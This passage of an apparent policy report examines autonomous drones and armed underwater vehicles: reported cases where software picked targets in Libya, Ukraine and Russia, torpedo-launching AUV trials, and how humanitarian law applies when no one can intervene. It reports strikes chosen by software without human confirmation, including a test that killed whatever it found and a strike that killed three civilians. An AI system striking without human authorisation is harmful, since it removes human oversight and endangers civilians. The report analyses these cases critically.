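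Both studies predate the recent American trials, and their judgement that military swarms were far from ready now looks too pessimistic. The trials have not solved the verification problem, though. Destroying three inflatable tanks shows that a swarm can work once, but reveals little about rare interactions among many drones.

Some limits are easier to guarantee because they do not depend on how the drones interact. If every drone has a reliable monitor that prevents it from attacking outside a box, the swarm will make no attacks outside the box, however many drones it has. A limit on the total number of attacks is harder to guarantee because the drones have to communicate to keep count. Suppose a commander allows a swarm of 20 to make six attacks, and each drone counts the attacks it hears about. If the swarm splits into two groups that lose contact with each other before the first attack,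 each group could make six, for a total of 12.

Before launch, the commander could instead give six of the drones permission for one attack each and the others none. The swarm could then make no more than six attacks, even if every message between the drones failed. But a lawful target might escape because the drones close enough to strike it didn't have permission.

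## How much have drones in combat decided for themselves?

In most documented attacks that a drone finished alone, a person had already chosen the target. Several reports describe drones that also chose the target, but the evidence for these cases is weaker and comes mostly from manufacturers or from one side in a war. The table lists the main cases from oldest to newest.

| Case | Who chose the target | What the drone did without a link | Evidence |
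|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Disputed | Possibly searched for and attacked convoys and troops | Two paragraphs in a UN report, which the maker disputes |
| "Terminator" test, Ukraine, about mid-2024 | Reportedly software, in an area people chose | Searched for targets and attacked them | The supplier's account, which Ukraine has not confirmed |
| V2U, Ukraine, from February 2025 | Reportedly software | Navigated, selected a target and attacked | Ukrainian intelligence |
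| Operation Spiderweb, Russia, June 2025 | Operators, at least while the link lasted | Continued to a bomber and struck it | Press accounts and competing damage counts |
| Strikes with Auterion software, Ukraine, up to 2026 | Operators chose or confirmed it | Followed the target to impact | The chief executive's count |
| Petrol station, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Reportedly software, in an area people chose | Selected an object and struck it | Wreckage that Ukrainian investigators examined |

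### When a person picks the target and the drone finishes

Auterion is supplying terminal guidance, or target lock, for 50,000 Shrikes, small Ukrainian attack drones. According to Assodigitale's *Ucraina, accordo da 100 milioni per dotare 50.000 droni di IA* (2026), the operator can mark a target up to half a mile away and can cancel the attack or pick another target while the radio works.

At 100 km/h, a drone covers half a mile in about 29 seconds, so the operator's last view of the target is usually less than a minute old when the drone hits. People can still walk into the area in that time.

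A press report reposted as *Ukranian Drones* describes a similar attack in 2025 on a warehouse in Borysivka. A drone called the Bumblebee continued towards the building without commands from its operators, adjusting its own heading and speed, and exploded against an outer wall. Drones flown remotely by human pilots had missed the same building. A second drone filmed the hit, but it was unclear whether any Russian soldiers were hurt.

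Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that drones using its technology had made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI. Hundreds of these used onboard automatic target recognition. Meier said that a person must currently confirm any target the software selects, though a system that did everything without an operator was technically possible. If a person confirmed the target in all 6,000 strikes, they were semi-autonomous under the American definitions, and "autonomous" refers to how the drones reached their targets.

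The figure is also weak evidence of how often the drones hit. Meier writes in *50,000 Drones. A new Era for Auterion and the whole Western industry* that Auterion has delivered 33,000 strike kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract. Dividing 6,000 by 33,000 gives 18%, but this is not a hit rate, because units may not have used all the kits and some of the strikes may have involved other equipment.

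CSIS's earlier study of AI in the Ukrainian war roughly estimated a success rate of 10% to 20% for drones that need constant manual control and 70% to 80% for drones that can finish the approach themselves. The estimate did not come from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software.

According to Assodigitale, a Shrike with the software costs about $2,000, compared with $400 for the manual version, so it has to hit five times as often to cost the same per hit. At the midpoints of CSIS's hit-rate ranges, it does, and each hit costs about $2,700 with either version. The software would still save crews time, since they would need only one or two guided drones per hit instead of about seven manual ones. None of these figures show whether the operator marked the right target.

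The Hornet loitering munition is harder to classify. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Hornet has a range of more than 200 km and an optical system for autonomous detection, tracking and engagement. That description could fit either a weapon that attacks whatever it detects or one that sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval. We therefore can't tell from the number of Hornets launched how many targets the software chose.

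The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that coordinates small groups of drones and works out when each bomber should act. The company says in Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* that operators must authorise any attack.

### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack long-range bombers at airfields deep inside Russia. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, operators flew the drones remotely, and on-board software took over if the signal lagged or failed. Engineers had trained the software on pictures of bombers so it could recognise good points to strike. When the camera picture matched the stored target, the drone accelerated into the bomber.

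Just Security adds that operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could identify and prioritise targets themselves. If the link failed after an operator had picked a bomber, the drone only had to finish the approach, but if the link failed earlier, the software may have picked the bomber. Either way, people had chosen the airfield and the type of aircraft. Few other objects at a bomber base look like a bomber, so the software was much less likely to pick something civilian than it would be on a busy road.

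Ukraine's security service claims the drones hit 41 aircraft, while conservative counts put the number of bombers destroyed at a dozen or more. Neither count separates the aircraft that operators struck from those that drones struck after losing contact.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that drones chose their own targets concerns the Libyan civil war. In spring 2020, forces of the UN-backed government, with Turkish support, drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that drones hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, as one of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in use. It said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection, giving them a "fire, forget and find" capability.

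The claim takes up two paragraphs of a 548-page report, and its wording is ambiguous. The panel attributed the attacks to remotely operated combat drones "or" autonomous weapons, so pilots may have carried out some or all of them. The panel wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack without requiring a connection, but they may still have had one, and the sentence has no footnote. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to the Pantsir air-defence systems used by Haftar's troops, though news reports took it to mean the troops themselves.

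The drone's maker, STM, denied the claim. Its chief executive told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike, according to EurAsian Times. However, STM's brochure *KARGU* advertises fully autonomous navigation and the ability to detect and strike moving targets. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could field an autonomous attack capability but that its armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order.

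These denials are about how people are supposed to use the drone. Demir described the Turkish armed forces' procedure, while the panel was writing about Libyan government forces. Turkish advisers worked with those forces, but a Libyan crew may not have followed Turkish rules.

Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a 2021 Verge article in which two specialists disagree. Zak Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, thought the panel "heavily implies" that machine learning selected targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London said the drone could be used autonomously, but "we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald's caution seems justified because government forces were also using howitzers and rockets in the same fighting, which makes it hard to link any death to one weapon.

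### A test near Chasiv Yar

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a much clearer case of drones choosing their own targets to New Scientist in 2026. Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026) reproduces part of the interview. Crews launched ten quadcopters towards the front line, and they flew 3 to 5 km in about 10 minutes before entering "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. Operators had no video and no way to call the drones back. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they found in the area, and that the company ran the test once and never extended it.

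Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. People chose the area and the time, but by this account nobody chose the individual targets.

The evidence that the drones killed anyone is indirect. According to UNIAN, human pilots later flew other drones over the area and saw a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and Kokhanovskyy's side concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, so something else might have killed them. It is also unclear how well the drones picked targets compared with human pilots.

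Ukraine has not confirmed the test. One Ukrainian commander said their pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, but that can't be its general practice, because its forces are receiving terminal guidance for tens of thousands of drones.

### The V2U and a strike on a petrol station

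Russia deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025. Just Security, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reports that it is a loitering munition that can find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where radio control is impossible. *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, in International Business Times, reports that it carries an Nvidia computer and navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia chose this method because jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable.

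In July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Ukrainian investigators concluded that people had sent the drone to the general area and that its software had then picked the target. They thought it was probably aiming at propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Ruberry (2026) notes that Nvidia's minicomputer is not sold in Russia but buyers can get it through resale markets.

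The investigators found Nvidia computers in the wreckage of this drone and others from the region, but no communication antennas. Air-defence commanders therefore suspected that the drones were choosing their own targets, and International Business Times reports that further forensic work confirmed this.

The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio or could have called it off. They are weaker evidence that the software chose the tanks, because people could have loaded the coordinates or a picture of that petrol station before launch. If the investigators are right, the software may have recognised the tanks correctly and still caused the deaths of three civilians, because a target profile for fuel tanks doesn't distinguish a military depot from a petrol station.

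### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

In a July 2026 paper, CSIS wrote that no one had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia had come closest with the V2U. But CSIS also called the V2U "fully autonomous" in that paper and later said that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems.

The conflict comes partly from differing definitions. Under CSIS's definition, a drone receives only a goal, then plans its route, navigates without satellites, identifies a target and chooses how to strike it. A V2U that follows a planned route to a town and picks a target there would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition but would not meet CSIS's stricter one. This difference does not explain why CSIS also calls the V2U fully autonomous.

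The Zaporizhzhia findings, which became public in August, strengthen the case that Russia has used drones whose onboard systems select targets. They do not show that a drone planned a whole mission.

Accounts of the war in Iran mostly concern AI that helps people choose targets before they launch a weapon. According to Small Wars Journal, AI may help to detect, identify or rank targets under current American practice, but a person makes the final decision to attack. This use of AI is therefore not evidence that drones selected targets after losing contact.

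### Why outsiders can seldom tell

Whether a person or a drone chose the target often depends on a software setting that leaves no visible trace. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. The Observer reports that the remains of a Kargu-2 were recovered in Libya, which shows that the drone was there but not how its crew was using it.

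Investigators can learn more from some parts than from others. A powerful on-board computer shows that a drone could run an AI model, but the model might only have navigated or followed a target that a person had marked. A drone without a radio antenna could have been controlled through a fibre-optic cable, though investigators might then find a spool or a length of fibre. Hardware also reveals little about later software changes. Auterion, for example, says a future update will let its Shrikes operate as swarms without new parts.

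Video has similar limits. Footage from a second drone may show the attacking drone turning towards a truck and diving, but a pilot, terminal guidance or on-board target selection could each produce that movement. The attacking drone's own video would be more useful if it showed an operator marking the truck. But if the link failed before that point, the operator's recording would end too early to show who or what chose the target.

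The people who know how a drone was set up often have reasons to describe it in a particular way. Just Security points out that defence contractors tend to use whatever terms win contracts, which can lead them to overstate autonomy. A government accused of an unlawful attack may understate it, while the side under attack may want to present its enemy's weapons as uncontrolled. To establish how much a drone decided for itself, investigators would usually need its mission file, its software settings or the crew's records, and perhaps only the military that launched it has them.

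## What can armed underwater vehicles do now, and who decides to fire?

Armed AUVs are at an earlier stage than armed aerial drones. Two navies have shown that a large AUV can carry and launch a heavyweight torpedo, and Ukraine says its underwater drones have hit a submarine in port. But no AUV is publicly confirmed to have found, chosen and attacked a target by itself in war. The few naval officers who have discussed this publicly expect people to stay in charge, which leaves open how an order to fire would reach a submerged vehicle.

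### What each mission asks of people

How much human control an AUV needs depends mostly on what happens after it finds something.

| Mission | Who decides what to do about a find | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Naval staff who check the recordings | A submarine passes unnoticed, or a warship sails for nothing. |
| Mine hunting | People, who can take their time | A missed mine sinks a ship. |
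| Mine laying | People choose the place; the mine reacts to whichever ship comes | A mine in the wrong place sinks a neutral ship. |
| Work on seabed cables | People choose the cable before launch | Civilians lose their communications. |
| Attack with torpedoes | An operator if there is a link, otherwise the software within its limits | The torpedo sinks the wrong vessel. |
| Attack by the AUV itself | The same | The same, and the AUV cannot be used again. |

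Britain's Atlantic Net, a surveillance service that the Ministry of Defence announced on 10 November 2026, leaves any use of weapons to people. Uncrewed vessels and underwater drones will patrol the North Atlantic and record sounds, which AI software will sort. Naval staff will analyse the results and alert crewed submarines and warships if they find something, according to SlashGear's *$120M 'Atlantic Net' Will Hunt Russian Submarines That Could Attack Underwater Cables*. The staff lose a little time if the software mistakes a whale for a submarine, but they may never hear a real submarine if the software discards its sound.

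An AUV moves from surveillance towards attack when it finds targets for other vessels to strike. Popular Science's *Australia’s stealthy military drone sub will be called Ghost Shark* suggested that limiting Australia's new AUV to this role at first would avoid the question of a machine deciding to kill. A person would still order the shot, but if a ship fired at a contact that only the AUV had heard, that person would rely entirely on the AUV to identify it.

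Slow communication links matter much less in mine hunting, because a mine on the seabed does not move. *SOF Week 2026* (Camargos Pereira, 2026) reports that the US Navy's Knifefish maps the seabed and detects buried mines, and that its Razorback can leave and rejoin a submarine underwater. People can study what these vehicles find before anyone acts on it.

People choose a minefield in advance, but an AUV laying the mines could miss it. With the 0.5% navigation drift described earlier, it could be 2 km off after 400 km. Some mines also select their own targets. The War Zone's *China Tested An AI-Controlled Submarine-Hunting Underwater Drone A Decade Ago* describes Hammerhead, a mine that the US Navy was developing in 2021 with parts from the older CAPTOR. It would wait for months, then use sonar to find a target and a torpedo to attack it. A navy could forbid its AUVs to fire and still have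 them lay mines like this.

Undersea cables don't move and people know where they are, so a machine working on them hardly has to recognise anything. An attack could still cause widespread harm. London Business News' *British robot submarine fires torpedo in a chilling warning to Russia* relays a Reuters report from September 2026 that British, Norwegian and American forces disrupted a Russian operation near Svalbard. The Russians had allegedly used deep-sea equipment to practise attacks on fibre-optic cables that carry data from one of the world's largest satellite ground stations.

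### What the Excalibur test proved

The torpedo launch from Excalibur in September 2026 was part of Project Broadsword, a joint British and American effort. Broadsword belongs to the technology branch of AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. An American naval office approved the project in February, only seven months before the launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. and UK navies successfully launch 3,700-pound submarine-sinking torpedo*.

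The Mk 48 torpedo weighs about 1.7 tonnes and is 19 feet long, almost half the length of Excalibur. Military Times reports that the torpedo was too long for the vehicle's payload bay. Excalibur has no torpedo tubes, so engineers hung it from a cradle under the hull. They also gave the vehicle a special management system to fire and control the torpedo during the three-week experiment, according to Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements*.

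The torpedo was an exercise weapon with no explosive warhead, though the British government called the launch a live firing. Allison (2026) reports in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* that the work focused on the connections between the torpedo and the vehicle. An AUV has to hold and release the torpedo, exchange electrical signals with it and give it instructions in a form its software accepts. The test showed that a British vehicle could do all this with an American weapon.

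In the published reports, neither navy claims that Excalibur found, identified or chose a target. The reports don't specify who gave the command to fire, or over what link. The test could have met all of the two navies' aims with a person on shore giving that command. It is therefore strong evidence that an AUV can launch a torpedo, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an AUV could be trusted to decide when to fire.

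Excalibur's earlier demonstration of remote control also leaves open how well commands can reach a submerged vehicle. In July 2025, a centre in Australia, more than 10,000 miles from Excalibur's home port of Plymouth, controlled the vehicle in British waters. The Royal Navy (2025) said it had communicated with Excalibur while the vehicle was submerged. Satellites and cables can carry a command from Australia to Britain in a fraction of a second. Sending it the last stretch through the water is harder, and the Royal Navy did not explain how it did this or how much data got through.

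The next stage, Project CUTLASS, will use the Dive-XL, an AUV made by Anduril. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) reports that the project will cover tactical scenarios and command and control. Command and control means who may give which orders and how those orders arrive, so CUTLASS will probably have to address firing authority, which Broadsword did not have to do.

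### The vehicles navies are building

Large AUVs have proved harder to build than their supporters expected. The table gives the state of the main programmes in late 2026.

| Vehicle | Country | Weapons | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | United States | Can lay mines | About five years late |
| Dive-XL | United States | Can release Copperhead, a smaller AUV that can carry an explosive | Selected for a Pentagon programme in March 2026 |
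| Ghost Shark | Australia | None confirmed, but the maker expects to add some | In production |
| HSU100 and AJX002 | China | Undisclosed | Shown at a parade in September 2025 |
| Poseidon | Russia | Nuclear warhead | In the "final stage" of work, according to President Putin |

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in July 2026 that repeated setbacks had delayed Boeing's Orca by around five years, according to *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026). Camargos Pereira lists Orca among the vehicles the US military currently operates, but Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor that the United States has no major operational programme for large AUVs. Both could be true if the Navy has some Orcas but is still testing them.

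The Dive-XL has a range of about 2,000 nautical miles, twice what the Pentagon's programme required, according to SlashGear's *The US Navy Wants This Autonomous Sub For Deploying Heavy Payloads*. At 3 knots, it would take almost four weeks to travel that far. Anduril advertises the vehicle's ability to stay submerged for long periods as a way to avoid detection, but this also lengthens the time it can spend without new orders. If it released a Copperhead far from shore, an operator trying to stop the attack might have to reach the smaller vehicle through the larger one.

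Marine Technology News' *Unmanned Vessels Proliferate in today's "Hybrid Navy Extravaganza"* (2026) reports that Cellula, the maker of the long-range Envoy, is supplying a fuel-cell AUV called Guardian for the same Pentagon programme as Anduril.

Australia has moved faster. It awarded Anduril a contract worth A$1.7 billion (US$1.12 billion) for a fleet of Ghost Sharks, according to Ocean News' *Ghost Shark Moves from Prototype to Fleet in Three Years*. Military Machine, a less reliable source, gives a fleet size of dozens of vehicles and a first delivery date of January 2026, for acceptance tests at sea. The Strategist's *Sharks for filling the moat* says one obvious job will probably be collecting radio and radar signals. It also quotes the head of Anduril's regional business as saying that Ghost Shark would evolve with "new weapons" and "smarter autonomy". A vehicle that enters service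 as an unarmed scout may therefore be armed later, and its owners would then need to review the whole system again.

Jones said that China has displayed AUVs for carrying torpedoes, special forces and supplies, but that outsiders can't tell whether the vehicles are operational or meant to mislead. Observers can tell from a parade that China can build a hull of that size, but not whether the vehicle can navigate for a week or what it is permitted to do when it finds a ship.

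Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a warhead that could destroy a city. Because a city does not move, people could choose the target before launch, and the weapon would not have to tell one ship from another. But they might not be able to call it back, because seawater limits communication with Poseidon as it does with any other AUV. North Korea also says it has tested a nuclear-capable underwater drone.

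### Two reported attacks

The most detailed account of an AUV attacking without an operator comes from China. In 2021, the South China Morning Post's *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s* described a newly declassified paper by Liang Guolong and colleagues at Harbin Engineering University. In 2010, the team reportedly sent an AUV along a set route about 10 m below the surface, apparently in or near the Taiwan Strait. At another location, they placed a device that imitated submarine noise.

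When the AUV's sonar picked up the noise, the vehicle switched to combat mode. It circled in a hexagonal pattern and pointed its sonar at different sources of sound while its software filtered out background noise and tried to identify the target. It then fired one torpedo without a warhead, which hit the device. The researchers wrote that no humans took part.

The War Zone reports that the journalist David Hambling could not find the paper on the journal's website and thought the launch might have been a simulation. The newspaper had also published stories about extraordinary Chinese weapons that never appeared. But the university has long had ties to the Chinese military, so it could plausibly have worked with a real torpedo.

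Even if the trial happened as described, it was an easy test of whether the AUV could pick the right target. The team had put a target in the water for it to find, and the account mentions no friendly or neutral submarine that it had to leave alone. The trial would show that in 2010 an AUV could detect a submarine-like noise and hit its source, but it would provide little evidence of how often such a vehicle would attack the wrong submarine.

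On 15 December 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that underwater drones called Sub Sea Baby had disabled a Russian submarine docked at Novorossiysk on the Black Sea. Russia's Black Sea Fleet replied that none of its ships, submarines or crews there had suffered damage. Reuters (2025) confirmed the location of an SBU video that shows a large explosion at a pier near the submarine.

The video does not show clearly what caused the explosion or how much damage it did. The War Zone's *Ukraine Claims World’s First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025) notes that no drone is visible in it. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) repeated its own claim in *SSU declares russian submarine commander suspect*, which adds little evidence. Some kind of attack clearly took place, and a hit by an underwater drone seems plausible.

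Nobody has explained publicly how the drone navigated a crowded harbour. Operators steer the SBU's similarly named surface boat, the Sea Baby, from screens inside a van, according to Castanet's *Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone it says can strike anywhere*. They could not steer a submerged drone by ordinary radio. Because the submarine was at a pier, people could have chosen it before launch, and on-board software may only have had to navigate. The strike is therefore not evidence that an AUV selected its own target.

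### Who gives the order to fire?

On a crewed submarine, computers help find and track targets. But sonar operators use their eyes and ears to decide whether a vessel is friendly, and the captain makes the final decision, according to the South China Morning Post. Liang wrote that an uncrewed submarine's systems for detecting and assessing targets must be able to decide completely independently. This is an engineer's view of what the vehicle needs to work, not evidence of what China's navy would permit it to do.

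American officers have put more weight on human direction. Captain James Clark, who commands a naval special warfare task force, said in May 2026 that the "human is going to tell the machine" what to do and how. That could mean a person chooses each target, or that a person sets a patrol area and a target profile and then loses contact with the vehicle for ten days. Clark added that operators will need to build trust in these systems.

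Gary Roughead, a former head of the US Navy, expects people to keep control over the use of force, except in immediate self-defence. An AUV that had to wait for permission to defend itself would usually be lost. For example, an enemy torpedo approaching at 40 knots from 5 km away would arrive in about four minutes, while a sonar image would take more than 13 minutes to reach an operator over a 1 kbit/s acoustic link.

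But self-defence is a weaker reason to fire when there is nobody on board. If the AUV waits, its navy may lose an expensive machine. If it mistakes some other noise for an incoming torpedo and fires back, it may kill the crew of a vessel that had not attacked it. A self-defence exception also lets the software fire without permission whenever it judges that an attack is under way. A cautious navy could let the AUV turn away or release a decoy on its own, but require an order before it fires a torpedo. The case for acting at once is stronger when an AUV is guarding a crewed ship, though its operators should then be close enough to stay in contact.

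Official plans could allow armed underwater vehicles more independence. The War Zone quotes a US Navy budget request for 2021 that sought an "autonomous unmanned undersea weapon system" to give large AUVs the ability to attack, under a programme called CLAWS. "Autonomous" might refer only to navigation or also to the choice of target, so, as with the drones in Ukraine, we cannot tell from the word alone who decides to fire.

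### How the sea changes the problem

Some parts of the sea contain very few civilians, which is a large advantage for human control. A drone over a town may have hundreds of people in view, whereas an AUV below 100 m in the open ocean will meet hardly any civilian vessels at its own depth. A rule that allows attacks only on deep targets therefore protects merchant crews even if the recognition model is poor. Research submersibles are an exception, and other countries' AUVs could also cause confusion. Indonesian fishermen, for example, have found what appear to be Chinese underwater gliders.

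The advantage mostly disappears when the AUV may attack surface ships, which the Mk 48 can also sink. Merchant ships usually broadcast their identity by radio, but a submerged AUV can't receive the broadcast. It has to raise an antenna or judge by sound, and the best model Hashemi and colleagues tested sorted civilian ships by type correctly only about two-thirds of the time. In a busy strait, even a model with a low error rate would be dangerous. If 60 merchant ships pass each day and the model mistakes one in 200 for a warship, the AUV will raise about three false alarms in ten days, and it might not meet a real warship in that time.

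Each mistake with a torpedo could also kill more people than a typical drone strike. An aerial drone with a small charge might hit one truck. Submarines that carry the Mk 48 have crews of 100 to 140, according to Tom's Hardware, and some passenger ferries carry many more. A cap of two torpedoes would be a tight limit for a drone swarm, but it would still allow two mistakes of this scale.

Submarines are also difficult to identify because they try not to be heard. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that physics keeps the seas "far from transparent" despite progress in AI. A quiet submarine may give the model only a faint, brief sound to work with. Even a clear recording would not show whose submarine it was, as with the neutral Class K submarine in the ten-day patrol. Russia has sold Kilo-class submarines, the type that Ukraine says it hit, to countries including India, China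 and Vietnam. Sinking a neutral country's submarine could bring that country into the war.

However, events at sea often leave more time for a decision. A submarine that is only passing through does not have to be sunk within seconds. An AUV could report it and let a crewed vessel take over, or follow it at a distance if the AUV is fast enough. The navy would miss some chances to attack this way, but fewer in a narrow strait near its own coast, where it can install listening stations and relay buoys, than on a distant patrol.

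Navies have also long protected their own submarines by assigning them separate waters. A commander could limit an armed AUV to an area that friendly submarines have orders to avoid, and allies could share enough of their plans to protect their submarines the same way. Neutral navies have no such arrangement with the commander and normally keep their submarines' positions secret.

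## What does the law require when nobody can intervene?

No treaty requires a person to stay in contact with a weapon until it strikes. But international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires people to check their targets, limit harm to civilians and call off attacks that turn out to be unlawful. As Anews notes, this law already covers autonomous weapons, although states have not agreed on a dedicated treaty. Lawyers disagree about how much of the checking a commander can finish before launch.

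The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. They include Britain, Australia, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as legally required, still binds those six, and its basic rules on attacks are much the same.

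Under Article 49, the Protocol's rules on attacks apply to naval warfare that may affect civilians on land, but otherwise leave the law of naval warfare unchanged. The duties of a commander whose AUV hunts submarines therefore come mainly from customary law. Experts restated that law in the San Remo Manual of 1994, which includes similar duties to verify targets and to cancel or suspend attacks.

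### The rules on attacks

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank or an enemy warship normally qualifies by its nature, but a civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers qualifies only while the army is using it. A commander can therefore classify warships in advance far more reliably than trucks.

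Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for this comparison. An attack on a tank may be lawful in an empty field but unlawful if the tank is beside a full apartment building.

Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations.

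| Rule | What people can settle before launch | What may depend on the moment of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Which kinds of object are lawful targets | Whether this object is one of them, and still is |
| Proportionality | The worst civilian harm the weapon could do in its area | Who is near the target, and what destroying it still achieves |
| Precautions in choosing weapons and targets | The weapon, the warhead, the area and the time | Which of several possible targets endangers civilians least |
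| Duty to cancel or suspend | An expiry time, and conditions for holding fire | Whether anyone has learned of a reason to stop |

### Can a commander finish the legal judgement at launch?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, thinks a commander can lawfully use a weapon when nobody can intervene, but only under strict limits. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the commander has to judge beforehand every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period in which it operates. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict such weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians.

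One of its examples is a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine. A merchant ship is less likely to trigger this weapon, but the neutral Class K submarine from the ten-day patrol still would.

Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that nobody can complete the judgement at launch, because the duty to verify applies to the particular object that the weapon will hit. Someone or something must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the object is a lawful target, and confirm that this is the object about to be struck. Before launching a Harpy, people can decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, but they cannot verify a particular radar because the drone has not found one yet.

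Sari argues that if only people may make these judgements, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a view that neither the ICRC nor most states hold. Sari would instead let a machine carry out part of the verification if it meets the standard the law sets for people.

States describe that standard differently. Norway's military manual requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. A weapon that attacked at every alarm from the recognition model in the earlier example, where 32% of alarms were correct, would fail even Norway's test. At the strict threshold, where 80% were correct, it would pass Norway's test but might fail the French and Spanish one. Sari thinks a fixed percentage is the wrong approach, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the harm a mistake could do.

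Proportionality is harder to delegate to a machine, and Sari accepts that current AI cannot weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Either a person must make the decision, which requires a communications link, or the weapon must break off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Sari and the ICRC disagree about the theory, but in practice both would largely confine an out-of-contact weapon to places without civilians.

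### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that civilian harm would be excessive. Sari, drawing on a 1973 commentary, explains that the drafters separated this duty from planners' duties because early observations may be wrong and circumstances may change.

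Suppose a swarm is flying towards a column of army trucks when headquarters learns that the trucks are now evacuating civilians. The operators must call off the attack if the link works, but if jamming has cut it, there are two ways to read their duty.

On the narrower reading, the duty binds only people who can still act. The operators must try every channel they have, but they do not break this rule if the order fails to arrive. In its summary, the ICRC describes the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel an attack. The law on ordinary weapons also supports this reading, since firing an artillery shell is not unlawful just because the crew cannot recall it.

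The broader reading forbids sending a weapon that nobody can recall into conditions that are likely to change. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid the duty to cancel an attack by choosing a weapon without a radio. The ICRC supports much of this view. It says that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because that duty continues. It wants users to be able to monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time.

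But even the ICRC does not insist on a permanent link, and would accept a weapon that its user cannot deactivate if the weapon has an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) supports a stricter rule, under which humans supervise the whole operation and can intervene. An AUV that is out of contact for most of the day could not comply with that rule.

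The narrower reading fits the words of the article better, since a fact has to become apparent to someone who can respond, but the article does not require this to be a person. Software can suspend an attack when its sensors detect a reason to, as the Harpy does if the radar stops transmitting. The software could not detect civilians under a truck's canvas cover, or learn that a neutral navy had changed a submarine's route.

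Even the narrower reading does not make every launch lawful, because attackers must consider less harmful weapons before they launch. The ICRC says that attackers may have to use a weapon that allows human intervention if one is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. Sari agrees that people must verify targets themselves where they can feasibly do it better than the machine. A commander with fibre-optic drones and a target 10 km away would therefore struggle to justify sending drones that search on their own among civilian traffic, but one hunting a submarine far from shore may have no comparable alternative.

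Time matters on either reading, because a commander can foresee far less during a ten-day patrol than during a shell's flight. An authorisation that expires shortens the period the commander must predict, but the treaty sets no maximum for that period.

The terms of a ceasefire would require an attacker to stop attacking an enemy submarine, but Article 57(2)(b) might not, because the submarine may remain a military objective after the ceasefire begins.

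### Is a long patrol one attack or several?

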